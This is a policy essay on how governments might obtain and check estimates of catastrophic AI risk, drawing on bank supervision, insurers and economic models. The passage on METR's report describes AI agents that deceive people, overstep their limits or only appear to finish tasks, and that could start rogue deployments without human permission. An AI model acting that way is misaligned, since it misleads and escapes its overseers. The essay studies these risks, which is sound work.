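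A company's estimate would share some of these faults, since its researchers chose the field for the same reasons and work closely together. But the scoring argument doesn't apply, because nobody scores a company's filing. Selection can also lower a company's estimate, because people who think the danger intolerable may refuse to join an AI company or may resign, as Jacob Coxon did. Commercial interests could bias the estimate in either direction. A low figure could help a company avoid regulation, while a high one might help established firms if it leads to rules that keep out newcomers. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control* (2026) urges readers to take Anthropic's warning seriously, but not as cover for entrenching American labs. A regulator therefore couldn't correct for bias just by lowering every company's estimate.

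Narayanan and Kapoor say much less about underestimates, which they put outside the essay's scope. They reasoned that people using high estimates to argue for restrictions had to address upward bias. That was a fair reply to the campaigners of 2024. But a developer that files an estimate of 0.01% is using a low number to argue that it may go ahead, so it should have to address downward bias.

### Doing without a number

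The obvious reply is that a regulator who refuses to use a probability still acts on one. Suppose a proposed rule would cost $80 billion, and the catastrophe in question would kill a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people. If the regulator values each life at $1 million, which is low by the standards of rich countries, the loss comes to $800 trillion. A rule is worth its cost when

reduction in probability × loss > cost,

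so this one is worthwhile if it lowers the probability by more than 80 billion ÷ 800 trillion, or 0.01 percentage points. An official who rejects it as too expensive is behaving as though the reduction were smaller than that. If the risk is 1%, the rule only has to remove a hundredth of it. If the risk is 0.01%, even removing all of it would only just justify the cost.

Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that this is why nobody should feed invented numbers into such a formula: with so many lives at stake, changing an estimate by a factor of 100 can turn a sensible policy into a reckless one. They want governments to choose policies that work across a range of possible risks and do some good even if the risk is negligible. This is good advice up to a point, and better information about AI incidents would probably meet that standard. But the standard excludes any policy that is worth having only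 if the risk is substantial, which makes sense only if the risk probably isn't substantial. They also assert in the essay that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. One reader asked in the comments how anyone could know that if the risk is so hard to estimate.

The reply therefore shows that a government can't avoid judging how likely the danger is, but not that it should adopt a company's number as its judgement. An official can work out the break-even figure without a forecast and then ask whether the evidence plausibly puts the benefit above it. A company's estimates would help answer that question only if the company gave two, one with the rule in place and one without it.

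### Parts of the risk that have data

Some events that might lead to a catastrophe, or be early signs of one, happen often enough to count. Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI doubled from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert on the 2026 panel expects $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. Anyone will be able to check these forecasts, and a developer that did badly on such questions would need to explain why.

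The difficulty is getting from the parts to the whole. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith split his estimate for 2070 into steps, which appear in Hadshar's comparison of forecasts:

- it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan and act strategically (65%);
- people have strong incentives to build and use them (80%);
- systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than superficially attractive ones that do (40%);
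- some of the systems in use seek power and do enormous damage, for example over $1 trillion (65%).

Each figure is conditional on the earlier steps having happened, so the overall probability is their product, about 14%. Trends in computing and investment provide some evidence for the first two figures, but there is hardly any data on the 40%. A reader who thinks 4% is more plausible gets a total of 1.4%, and good data on the other steps wouldn't settle that disagreement.

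This reply therefore works for nearby dangers but only partly for extinction. Splitting the estimate still helps, because a regulator can then ask the company why it believes the 40%, a much better question than why it believes the 14%.

In their 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor recommended forecasting AI's abilities and economic effects rather than extinction. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) now call advanced AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. They plan to test that possibility repeatedly with long, open-ended tasks. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents had written. Kapoor and his colleagues want society to become more resilient and treat alignment as one defence among many. These newer views don't supply the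 past cases or the theory that Narayanan and Kapoor found missing in 2024, so they are compatible with their objection to extinction estimates.

### What disagreement is worth

Wide disagreement about the risk justifies funding research more than it justifies adopting the average estimate, because it shows that neither side has an argument strong enough to convince the other. Averaging can still turn disagreement into a reason to act. Suppose half of a regulator's advisers put the risk at 0.1% and the other half at 10%, and the regulator has no grounds for preferring either half. The average is about 5%, so the worried half largely determines the expected loss. Narayanan and Kapoor would object to the equal weights, since they think the numbers mostly measure how much different people worry. Their objection has merit, because equal weighting would let any group move policy just by naming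 an enormous probability.

In 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. The two groups nearly agree about harm on this scale, and fifty deaths is close to the threshold in California's law. Their large disagreement in the 2022 tournament was about human extinction, which is a much more extreme outcome.

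Forecasters can agree on some decisions without agreeing on the probability of extinction. When the tournament's organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent catastrophes, both experts and superforecasters gave AI the largest share, although their medians for extinction differed by a factor of eight. A regulator might therefore make the same decision about funding more safety research whether the probability was 0.38% or 3%. Its decision about halting the training of new models might depend on which figure is right, and the estimates are still too weak to settle that.

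## Proposals to change who makes the estimate or who sees it

A government that distrusts developers' published estimates could collect them but keep them confidential, so that developers have less reason to distort them. It could instead get estimates from independent evaluators or from insurers, whose business already involves estimating the cost of disasters.

### Filing in secret

American bank supervisors already collect sensitive judgements that the public never sees. Examiners score every bank from one (best) to five (worst) on six things, including capital, management and ability to meet withdrawals, and give it an overall score. Only the bank's top managers learn the result, according to the Philadelphia Fed's *Should Regulators Reveal Information About Banks?*, and they may not reveal it without the supervisor's permission.

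Prescott (2008), in *Should Bank Supervisors Disclose Information About Their Banks?*, defended this secrecy, arguing that publishing the results would make the information harder to collect. Prescott and Slivinski (2009), in *The Costs and Benefits of Bank Supervisory Disclosure*, explained why. An examiner can't see everything inside a bank and has to rely partly on what its managers say. Managers who admit to a problem have to deal with the supervisor and, if the supervisor publishes, with frightened investors. Managers of a healthy bank have little to fear from either, but those of a weak bank may fear investors enough to keep quiet, which leaves the supervisor without the information when it matters most.

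An AI company that privately puts the risk at 10% might likewise be franker with an official than with its customers. But if it expects the regulator to delay its next model, it has a reason to report 1% even in secret. Secrecy would therefore probably increase candour more in California, where the emergency office can't block a model, than in Europe, where the Commission can restrict a model's access to the market.

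One reason for keeping banks' scores secret mostly doesn't apply to AI. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises national banks, warns that careless disclosure could drive customers away and lead to bank runs. A bank with a bad score can thus fail because the score was published. Publishing an estimate may lose an AI company some business, but it doesn't make the company's models any more dangerous.

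Secrecy also has to bind the companies themselves. Suppose five developers file estimates of 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 3% and 10%, and each is free to publish its own. Outsiders who know only the average, 2.9%, will think the 0.1% company more worried than it is, so that company publishes. The average of the other four is 3.6%, which gives the 0.5% company a reason to publish too, and so on until only the 10% company is silent and everyone can guess why. Prescott and Slivinski conclude from this sort of unravelling that a supervisor who wants secrecy must forbid banks to reveal their scores. A law forbidding an AI company to tell the public how dangerous it thinks its own work is would be much harder to defend. (The argument also assumes that a bank can't fake its score. A developer writes its own estimate, so the companies that publish might simply be the ones most willing to write down a low number.)

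According to a California Assembly analysis, an amendment to the state's SB 53 made risk assessments of models that developers use internally confidential. Developers would otherwise have had to disclose them publicly. Anthropic and several AI safety groups supported the amended bill.

Confidential reporting denies the public the chance to notice what the regulator has missed. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Bank Regulation and Supervision Can Weaken Financial Stability* (2024) gives the example of Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in 2023. If outsiders had known more about its investments and uninsured deposits, they might have raised an alarm before regulators saw the danger. In its August 2026 proposal to loosen the secrecy rules, the OCC concedes that they give confidentiality too much weight and make the agency harder to hold to account, though it still thinks supervision depends on candid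 exchange.

The loss would probably be greater for AI than for banking, because a state emergency office presumably knows less about AI than the Federal Reserve knows about banking, and so has more to gain from outside critics. Prescott and Slivinski suggest auditing the supervisor after a bank fails, but an audit after an AI catastrophe might come too late to be much use. A secret filing would also leave the public unaware of the odds, like the passenger in Häggström's taxi.

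A regulator could keep each developer's estimate confidential but publish pooled figures. Findings at individual American banks are confidential, for example, but *If Only We Knew the Problems Facing America's Banks* (Advisor Perspectives, 2024) reports that 18 large banks had a total of 221 unresolved supervisory findings in June 2023, up from 157 a year earlier. Pooling hides less when there are only a handful of companies. If the average of five developers' estimates rose from 3% to 5%, the sum of their estimates would have risen by ten percentage points, and any of the five could subtract its own change to find the combined change in the other four. Pooling works better if the regulator asks about the risk from the whole industry, because a high average then doesn't point to any one company's product.

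The other option is to delay publication. Under the OCC's proposal, information may lose its special protection after 25 years (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). Evan Hubinger's estimate covered the next ten years, so a 25-year delay would be useless for AI estimates. A delay of a year or two might protect a company's product launch and still leave the public time to react.

### METR's assessment of four companies

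In May 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published its first Frontier Risk Report, about the danger that AI agents might deliberately cause harm inside the companies that build them. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, such as writing and running software.) According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, including how their staff used those models.

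METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, which quotes METR's announcement. A company therefore couldn't soften METR's verdict, but it could withhold some of the evidence for it, and readers would then have to trust METR's account of that evidence.

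METR sorted its evidence into means, motive and opportunity. On means, it found that agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks if progress was easy to check, but that they were much weaker at strategy and stealth. On motive, it found that agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

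The verdict concerns what METR calls a rogue deployment, a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the companies' internal agents "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a minimal one, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. It expected more robust deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

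METR's verdict doesn't give a probability of a rogue deployment or of harm from one, and "plausibly" is about as vague as Anthropic's "very low". But the verdict is more informative than a risk rating because it describes a particular event and sets a limit on it. If a company had later discovered that a large rogue deployment had survived an active search that spring, the discovery would have shown that METR was wrong.

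METR's main weakness is that it needs an invitation. It negotiated the terms with the companies, with help from the law firm Neal & Leroy (2026), and discloses on its website that AI companies also give it access to models and free usage. This gives METR a reason to be tactful, but its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still concludes that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported one of its "very low" ratings. A law could remove the need for an invitation. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that regulators could require a risk assessment by outside auditors before the largest training runs.

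### Experts who do give numbers

Other outside groups produce numerical estimates but lack METR's access. In 2025, SaferAI, a French non-profit, published a set of models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Each model splits an attack into steps. Experts then estimate how an AI system with a given score on a test of hacking skill would change the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage they do. A simulation combines these estimates into a range for the total harm.

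This method is similar to Joe Carlsmith's step-by-step estimate but more elaborate, and it has two advantages. Cyberattacks are common, so the experts can start from records of real attacks and only have to guess how much AI changes them. The result also depends on a test score that anyone with access to the model can measure, so a regulator could update the estimate for each new model. The weakness is that the method relies on the experts' opinions about how test scores relate to real crime. A model that solves hacking puzzles in a test may not be much help to a gang attacking a hospital. The method would also be harder to apply to loss of control, which has no records to start from.

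### Asking insurers

METR and SaferAI risk their reputations on their judgements, but they don't lose money if they are wrong. Gabriel Weil, in an essay for AI Frontiers, objects to developers picking their own auditors and would rather have insurers back the assessments with capital. Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter also wants to use insurers, but mainly for their skill in estimating losses, and his plan doesn't require anyone to buy or sell insurance.

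Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, base their proposal on an exercise the US Treasury runs for terrorism. After the September 2001 attacks, Congress created a programme under which the government shares the cost of extreme terrorist attacks with insurers. Each year the Treasury publishes a scenario for an imaginary attack and asks insurers what it would cost them. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a cargo plane full of fuel into data centres in Virginia while others attack a large cloud provider with malware. All but the smallest insurers must answer, and a contractor pools the answers and removes the names before the Treasury sees them. The programme costs between $4 million and $7 million a year.

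The terrorism exercise supplies only half of what a catastrophe estimate needs, because insurers say how much the attack would cost and not how likely it is. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, add the other half. Their procedure goes in rounds:

1. An agency writes a detailed story of one catastrophe that hasn't happened.
2. A separate group of underwriters, the people who price risks for insurers, estimates the probability of that story over a given period and the loss if it comes true.
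3. Meanwhile the underwriters watch for real incidents and revise their estimates of those.
4. The agency combines the figures with the ones from earlier rounds.
5. It publishes the story and the new estimate.
6. It writes another story, and the underwriters start again.

In one of the paper's stories, a terrorist uses an AI system to design a poison that is cheap to make, produces it in a laboratory and leaves traces in twenty New York subway cars on a winter morning. Some 5,000 people ride in those cars before the city shuts the system down. Carpenter and colleagues don't put figures on this, but suppose that the underwriters gave it a probability of 1 in 500 a year and a loss of $10 billion. The expected loss is the product of the two:

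0.002 × $10 billion = $20 million a year.

A second story about the power grid might add another $20 million, and the total would keep growing as the agency thought of new disasters.

The paper also describes a countermeasure: somebody monitors AI systems for requests like the terrorist's, and security agencies respond by checking laboratories or warning passengers. If the underwriters thought this would cut the probability to 1 in 2,000, the expected loss would fall to $5 million, so the measure would be worth up to $15 million a year. An official can do more with that pair of estimates than with a single probability of catastrophe. But the measure's value depends on the initial estimate of 1 in 500. If an underwriter estimated 1 in 50,000 instead, the whole expected loss would be $200,000, and the monitoring might not be worth its cost.

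Carpenter and colleagues separate the writers from the underwriters so that the underwriters can read a terrifying story and still judge it very unlikely. They expect this to calm exaggerated fears. It may, but they also consider underwriters who are as anxious as the writers, and an honest exercise could just as well show that people aren't worried enough.

The paper acknowledges that nobody can check the underwriters' answers unless the catastrophe happens. It assumes that their errors about losses are random and average out to zero. This seems optimistic, because hundreds of insurers who learned their trade from the same past disasters could easily all be wrong in the same direction. The paper also proves that an analyst who skips the exercise will underestimate the risk, but the proof uses the underwriters' own estimates as the benchmark, so it can't show that those estimates are accurate.

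The total also leaves out every disaster that nobody has imagined, which could be most of the risk from a superintelligence that outwits its makers. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a misaligned AI might prefer harmful actions that people haven't thought of. They therefore think some of the stories should stay secret, which conflicts with step five.

It is also unclear how much money would be at stake. Underwriters normally risk their employer's money, but an insurer loses nothing by answering the Treasury's questions badly. Insurers may also have little ordinary AI business to learn from, since according to Econofact they often doubt that they could cover large AI losses and lack reliable data on them. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds, which would put real money at stake. Investors lose money if a specified disaster happens,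 so the interest they demand gives a rough idea of how likely they think it is. This could work for a $10 billion cyberattack but not for human extinction, because nobody would be left to collect the payout.

Still, the exercise is cheap, and a government could try it for a few years on disasters of a size that insurers understand. Even if the probabilities were worthless, officials might learn from the stories which safeguards were missing.

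### Independence, access and accountability

| | Secret filings | Assessments like METR's | Insurers' estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | None: the developer makes the estimate | Substantial, but companies can decline to take part | High: insurers don't build the models |
| Access to information | Everything the developer knows | Internal models and whatever else the companies share | The agency's story and public information |
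| Accountability | The company answers to the regulator, out of public view | METR answers in public, under its own name | Hard to assign if, as with terrorism, the answers are pooled without names |

The people who know the most about the models are the least independent of AI developers. Insurers are the most independent but know the least. METR comes closest to being both informed and independent, but its report gives no probability. A regulator could obtain one by choosing the evaluator itself, requiring companies to give the evaluator access, and asking for the probability of a specific event, such as a company discovering a large rogue deployment within the next six months. The regulator could publish the answer and keep the companies' evidence secret. After a few years of such questions, people could start to judge how accurate the evaluator's probabilities were.

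This wouldn't produce a trustworthy probability of extinction, since accuracy on six-month questions is weak evidence of accuracy about extinction. It would also need to be legally required, because the four companies that agreed to an assessment with conclusions in words might be less willing to accept one that produced a percentage.

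## Why developers might misstate their risk, and what banks did

AI companies know their own models better than any evaluator or insurer, so their estimates would be the most useful if a regulator could trust them. People usually suspect that companies will understate the risk, and this seems more likely when the estimate concerns a company's next model and goes to an official who can delay it. But companies also have reasons to exaggerate the risk, and an estimate can be badly wrong even if nobody meant to mislead.

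### Motives in both directions

A company can avoid trouble by reporting a low figure. If it tells the European Commission that its new model has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, it can expect questions and perhaps months of delay while its rivals sell theirs. It may also have to pay for better safeguards. If the model later helps somebody commit mass murder, the victims' lawyers may cite the figure in court and ask why the company released a product that, by its own estimate, had a 5% chance of causing a disaster.

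Developers can also benefit from giving a high figure. A company that says its technology might end the world implies that the technology is extremely powerful, which may appeal to investors and recruits. An executive who gives a frightening number can seem more responsible than one who gives none. A high figure may also lead to rules that keep out smaller competitors.

These motives affect different numbers, so they don't cancel out. A company that wants the industry regulated but wants to avoid restrictions itself would overstate the industry's risk and understate its own marginal risk. Suppose its staff privately believe that the industry carries an 8% risk over the decade and that their own company accounts for one percentage point of it. The company might report 15% for the industry and 0.1 percentage points for itself. A regulator who corrected for bias by raising both figures, or by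 lowering both, would make one of them less accurate.

Honest estimates can also be biased. Engineers who have spent years on a model's safeguards may trust them more than an outsider would. Competition adds another bias. Suppose a planned type of model carries a 2% risk, and five companies honestly estimate it at 0.5%, 1.5%, 2%, 2.5% and 3.5%, which average out to the true figure. If each company goes ahead only when its estimate is below 1%, only one builds the model, and its estimate is 0.5%, a quarter of the true risk. A penalty for lying wouldn't correct this bias, because all five estimates were honest.

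### Anthropic's thresholds

Anthropic has described this kind of pressure in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The safety policy, first published in September 2023, set out levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. One threshold in a later version was the ability to do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. If a model reached it, the company would have had to explain how it had reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

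Under the policy, Anthropic itself judged whether a model had crossed a threshold, and it gave this conflict of interest as one of its reasons for replacing the policy on 24 February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, summarises the argument: crossing the higher thresholds would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare them crossed. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, has said that he felt this pressure, although he doesn't think it led the company to make unreasonable decisions.

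The account is fairly credible, because a company gains little by admitting that its risk judgements were under commercial pressure, though people who want to replace a policy have a reason to stress its faults. It doesn't show that any particular judgement was false. In May 2025 Anthropic did switch on its third level of protections, because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Those protections were demanding but achievable. The pressure Karnofsky described came from the higher levels, which required defences against state-backed hackers that he thought the company couldn't build in time without something like a pause.

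The old policy also had an escape clause that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors weren't adopting similar ones. Williams and Freund think relying on it would have created another bad incentive, to argue that the marginal risk was small even when it wasn't.

Anthropic has dropped its commitment to pause and now publishes regular reports on the risk, however high it is. The company has less to lose by being frank, because admitting a high risk no longer obliges it to stop. But Williams and Freund fear that Anthropic has also become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A regulator would face the same difficulty, because the more consequences it attaches to a developer's estimate, the more reason the developer has to misstate it.

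### How much an unverifiable number can convey

Economists call a statement cheap talk if making it doesn't itself help or hurt the speaker and the listener can't check it. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) found that when the speaker and the listener want different things, the speaker can't credibly pass on an exact figure this way, only the range in which it falls.

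In a numerical example of the result, a new model's risk lies on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 is the safest model the regulator might face and 1 is the most dangerous. The scale only ranks severity, so 0.7 doesn't mean a 70% chance of catastrophe. The developer knows where its model lies, but the regulator knows only that every position is equally likely.

The regulator wants its response, on a scale from very light to very heavy, to match the risk, so it would respond to a risk of 0.5 with 0.5. The developer agrees that riskier models need heavier regulation but always wants the response to be 0.1 lower, so here it would want 0.4. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the response and the one it wanted. Duke University (2025) uses the same set-up in its lecture slides for a manager who wants to invest more than the shareholders do, except that the developer wants a lighter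 response than the regulator does.

Exact reports fail in this set-up. If the regulator believed whatever it heard, a developer whose estimate was 0.5 would report 0.4. Once the regulator learned to add 0.1, the developer would report 0.3, and the regulator would have to add 0.2. The developer would respond to any correction, however large, by lowering its report further.

A cruder report can work. Suppose the developer says only whether the risk is below or above some cutoff *c*. If the regulator hears "below", its best response is the middle of that range, *c*/2. If it hears "above", its best response is (1 + *c*)/2. A developer whose risk is exactly *c* must be indifferent between the two messages, or developers on one side of the cutoff would want to send the wrong one. Its preferred response, *c* − 0.1, must therefore lie halfway between the two responses on offer:

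*c* − 0.1 = ½ × [*c*/2 + (1 + *c*)/2] = (1 + 2*c*)/4

Multiplying by four gives 4*c* − 0.4 = 1 + 2*c*, so *c* = 0.7.

The regulator then responds with either 0.35 or 0.85. A developer at 0.75 would like a response of 0.65. It tells the truth and gets 0.85, which is 0.20 too high, because the available lie would get it 0.35, which is 0.30 too low.

There is no room for a third message. The same condition applies at every boundary, so each range must be shorter than the one below it by four times the bias, here 0.4. Three ranges would have lengths *L*, *L* − 0.4 and *L* − 0.8. For these to add up to 1, *L* would have to be about 0.73, which would give the top range a negative length. For a general bias *b*, the cutoff between two messages is ½ + 2*b*, which reaches 1 when *b* is 0.25. "Below *c*" then covers the whole scale, and the regulator learns nothing from the developer. If the bias were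 only 0.01, there would be room for seven ranges.

Compared with no messages, two messages still cut the regulator's average squared error by 63%, from 0.083 to 0.031. But "above 0.7" narrows the possibilities far more than "below 0.7" does, so an admission of high risk gives the regulator more information than a reassurance does.

This weakens one argument for demanding percentages, that they are more precise than words. If a developer's interests differ enough from the regulator's, the regulator can't take that precision at face value, and a filing of 0.37% may tell it no more than the word "low" would. The better argument, that a number makes clear what the company means by "low", still holds.

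In the model, the regulator knows which way the developer leans and by how much. An AI regulator may not know whether a company is hiding a danger or advertising one, so the model may understate the regulator's difficulty. It also overstates that difficulty by including nothing that deters lying. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, adds a deterrent, which could be random audits with fines, the effort of falsifying records, or a plain dislike of lying. As the deterrent gets stronger, more information gets through.

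Nearly everyone in Kartik's model still misreports, but the listener expects this and adjusts for it. Applied to AI, a regulator would expect companies to understate their risk, so a company that reported honestly would look more dangerous than it was. The regulator could infer the riskier developers' actual estimates from their reports, but the safest developers would all report risks at the bottom of the scale, where it could not easily tell them apart. California's ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk creates a penalty of this sort, but only to the extent that somebody can prove a stated probability false.

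### When silence gives a company away

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that self-interest can also lead to full disclosure. In their models, as Kartik describes them, the speaker can withhold information but can't lie.

Suppose a developer can either show the regulator an audited measurement of its position on the scale or say nothing. The safest developers would show theirs, which would make silence look worse, and the others would follow in turn. The same unravelling would undo a confidentiality scheme for banks' scores, but here it helps the regulator, which learns every developer's position without compelling anyone to disclose it.

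Without the audit the argument fails, and nobody can audit a probability of catastrophe. Any developer can write down a low one, so the regulator has no particular reason to think worse of a company that files nothing. But an outsider can check some of the facts behind the probability, such as whether testers broke through a model's filters, or how often the company's staff caught an AI agent exceeding its permissions. If a company refuses to release such results, a regulator may reasonably suspect that they are bad. (A company can also avoid embarrassing results by never running the test, so a regulator that relies on this suspicion should also require the tests.)

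Being able to check a claim may not be enough to keep it honest if honesty is expensive. *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) gives this as one reason why unravelling doesn't work on banks that report their own risks. An honest estimate can oblige a bank to raise more money from its shareholders.

### What German banks reported

A bank's capital is the funding that comes from its shareholders, and it absorbs the losses when loans go bad. Capital is expensive, so banks prefer to hold less of it. Under Basel II, a set of international banking rules that Germany introduced in 2007, a bank could use its own models to estimate the probability that each borrower would default within a year. The lower the estimate, the less capital the bank had to hold against the loan. Supervisors approved the models in advance, but the arrangement was otherwise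 close to what sceptics fear for AI, because the banks that took the risk also estimated it and saved money if the estimate was low.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used records from the German central bank to find out what happened. Of 1,603 banks, 45 adopted the new approach. Supervisors approved their models one loan portfolio at a time, which took years, so a single bank could have some loans whose capital depended on its estimates and others whose capital didn't. It reported default probabilities for both. These are the averages for 2008 to 2012:

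| | Estimate affected capital | Estimate did not affect capital |
|---|---|---|
| Default probability the banks reported | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Loans that defaulted within a year | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Interest rate charged | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The banks' estimates were slightly too pessimistic when nothing depended on them, but about two-thirds of the true rate when capital depended on them.

The two sets of loans might have differed in other ways, so the researchers also looked at firms that borrowed from two of these banks at once, where only one bank's estimate of the firm's chance of default affected that bank's capital. For the same firm in the same year, the estimates that affected capital were 22% to 29% lower.

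The banks charged higher interest on the loans they described as safer, which suggests that people at the banks privately thought those loans were riskier. This evidence is weaker than the rest because the researchers had to infer the rates from firms' accounts and could do so for only a small share of the loans.

The banks also understated risk most where doing so reduced their required capital most. Required capital rises steeply at the low end of the scale, so a small cut to an already low estimate greatly reduces the capital a bank needs. In the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, the banks reported an average default probability of 0.06%, but 0.53% of the loans defaulted, about nine times the reported figure. The researchers roughly calculated that the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital, an increase of 76%, if the rules had used actual default rates.

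Behn and colleagues found that banks' risk estimates were too low mainly for new loans. The underestimate was about 0.8 to 1 percentage points larger for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before. They don't accuse anybody of fraud, and they found no sign that banks lowered their estimates for existing loans once these began to affect capital, which supervisors would probably have noticed.

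One innocent explanation is that the bank most optimistic about a borrower is the most likely to win its business, just as the AI company most optimistic about a model is the most likely to build it. The researchers can't rule this out, but they think the interest rates are evidence that it isn't the full explanation. Either way, the banks held too little capital.

Supervisors had approved every model and still missed errors of this size because they checked hundreds of models one at a time and couldn't see the interest rates. Behn and colleagues could look at all the loans together and in hindsight. A small AI office that reads each company's filing separately would have much the same problem as the supervisors.

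### Different banks, same borrower

Large American loans often come from a group of banks, each of which holds a share and makes its own estimate of the probability that the borrower will default. Plosser and Santos used confidential estimates from fifteen very large banks for thousands of these loans between 2010 and 2013. They compared each bank's estimate with the median for the same loan in the same quarter. One bank's estimates were on average 25% below the median, and another's were 69% above it.

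The banks with less capital tended to give the lower estimates. When a bank's main capital ratio was one percentage point lower, its estimates were about 0.07 percentage points lower on average, for loans whose typical default probability was 0.7%. Individual banks' estimates also fell when their own capital did, which suggests the cause wasn't just that some banks are always bolder than others. The pattern was stronger for loans to private companies, where outsiders know less and the bank has more discretion.

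The study doesn't compare the estimates with actual defaults, so it shows which banks' estimates were low compared with the others' but not which were right. Its results are also hard to reconcile with the German ones. Behn and colleagues found the most understatement on the safest loans, which they explained by noting that a small cut there saves the most capital. Plosser and Santos found that weak banks understated risk more on risky loans, which they explained by noting that a bigger cut is necessary there to save the same amount. Both explanations start from the same curve. Part of the conflict may come from measurement, since the American study measures gaps in percentage points, and those gaps are naturally larger on risky loans. Even so, the pattern across safe and risky loans gives little support to a theory that could explain either result.

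Disagreement is not always a sign of bias. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent*, studied nine large American banks and also found that estimates for the same loan varied widely, but only a few banks were consistently high or low. Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, in *Banking on Disagreement*, trace the disagreement to differences in banks' models and private information as well as their incentives. If five AI companies gave different answers to the same question, a regulator would need to see the same company give the lowest answer repeatedly before suspecting it of understating its risk.

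A regulator could at least compare developers' estimates by asking every developer about the risk from the whole industry, or about one named model that they had all tested. Plosser and Santos found which banks tended to estimate low by comparing several banks' estimates of the same risk, without needing any defaults. But Plosser and Santos warn that formal comparisons may lead banks to report whatever they expect the others to report. That would be easy for AI companies that met regularly and employed each other's former staff.

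### Losses on the trading floor

Banks also report the risk on the securities they trade, and these reports can be checked against actual gains and losses every day. The usual measure is value-at-risk, the loss that a bank expects to exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. If a bank reports $50 million and loses $60 million in a day, that day counts as a breach. A riskier bank should report a higher figure, but any bank that reports honestly and measures well should have about one breach in a hundred trading days, or 0.63 per quarter.

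*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) collected these figures for 16 banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013, a total of 497 quarterly observations. The average was 0.54 breaches per quarter, almost exactly what it should be. That average combined long quiet periods with the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, when the banks averaged 1.52 breaches per quarter. UBS had 25 breaches in its worst quarter.

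Breaches can occur in a crisis even when a bank reports its risk honestly, so they are weak evidence of misreporting on their own. Stronger evidence is that they became more frequent after banks lost capital. After a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation (a typical-sized swing in this sample), it had about 1.17 more breaches in the next quarter, compared with the same bank at other times and with other banks in the same quarter. The link was stronger when the whole financial system was under stress, so the reports were least reliable when supervisors most needed them.

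The researchers used a threshold in the rules to test whether weak banks simply had models that broke down at bad moments. A bank with up to four breaches in a year is in the green zone. At five it enters the yellow zone, where it needs more capital and gets more scrutiny. A bank with four breaches therefore has a strong reason to avoid another, while a bank with five has already incurred much of the penalty. The quality of its model is unlikely to change suddenly between the fourth breach and the fifth. Yet banks just over the line had almost five times as many breaches in the following quarter as banks just under it. This is some of the best evidence in the three studies that incentives affected how banks reported their risk, and it also shows that a badly designed penalty for understating risk can encourage banks to understate it further.

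### Back-testing and floors

Supervisors use those breaches to adjust a bank's capital requirement, a procedure called back-testing. They multiply the reported value-at-risk by a factor that depends on the number of breaches in the past year. According to a presentation of the study by Begley and colleagues, the factor is 3.00 for up to four breaches and 3.40 for five, rising in steps to 4.00 for ten or more. Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty after banks lose $631m* reports one such penalty.

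Even with the maximum penalty, a bank can need less capital if it understates its risk. Suppose its true value-at-risk is $100 million. If it reports honestly, it needs $300 million of capital. If it reports $70 million and its losses follow a bell curve, it will have about 13 breaches a year and get the maximum factor of 4.00, but it will still need only 4 × $70 million, or $280 million. It will face extra scrutiny, but its requirement will be even lower in the months before the breaches add up, which is when a bank short of capital needs the relief.

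Floors limit how much a bank can gain by understating its risk. In 2017 the Basel Committee, which writes the international rules, agreed on a minimum for the default probabilities banks can use. It also agreed on an output floor, which limits how far a bank's own models can reduce its capital below what the standard approach would require. With a floor of 70%, for example, a bank that would need €100 million under the standard approach must hold at least €70 million, even if its own models produce a figure of €40 million. Understating its risk further would not lower that requirement.

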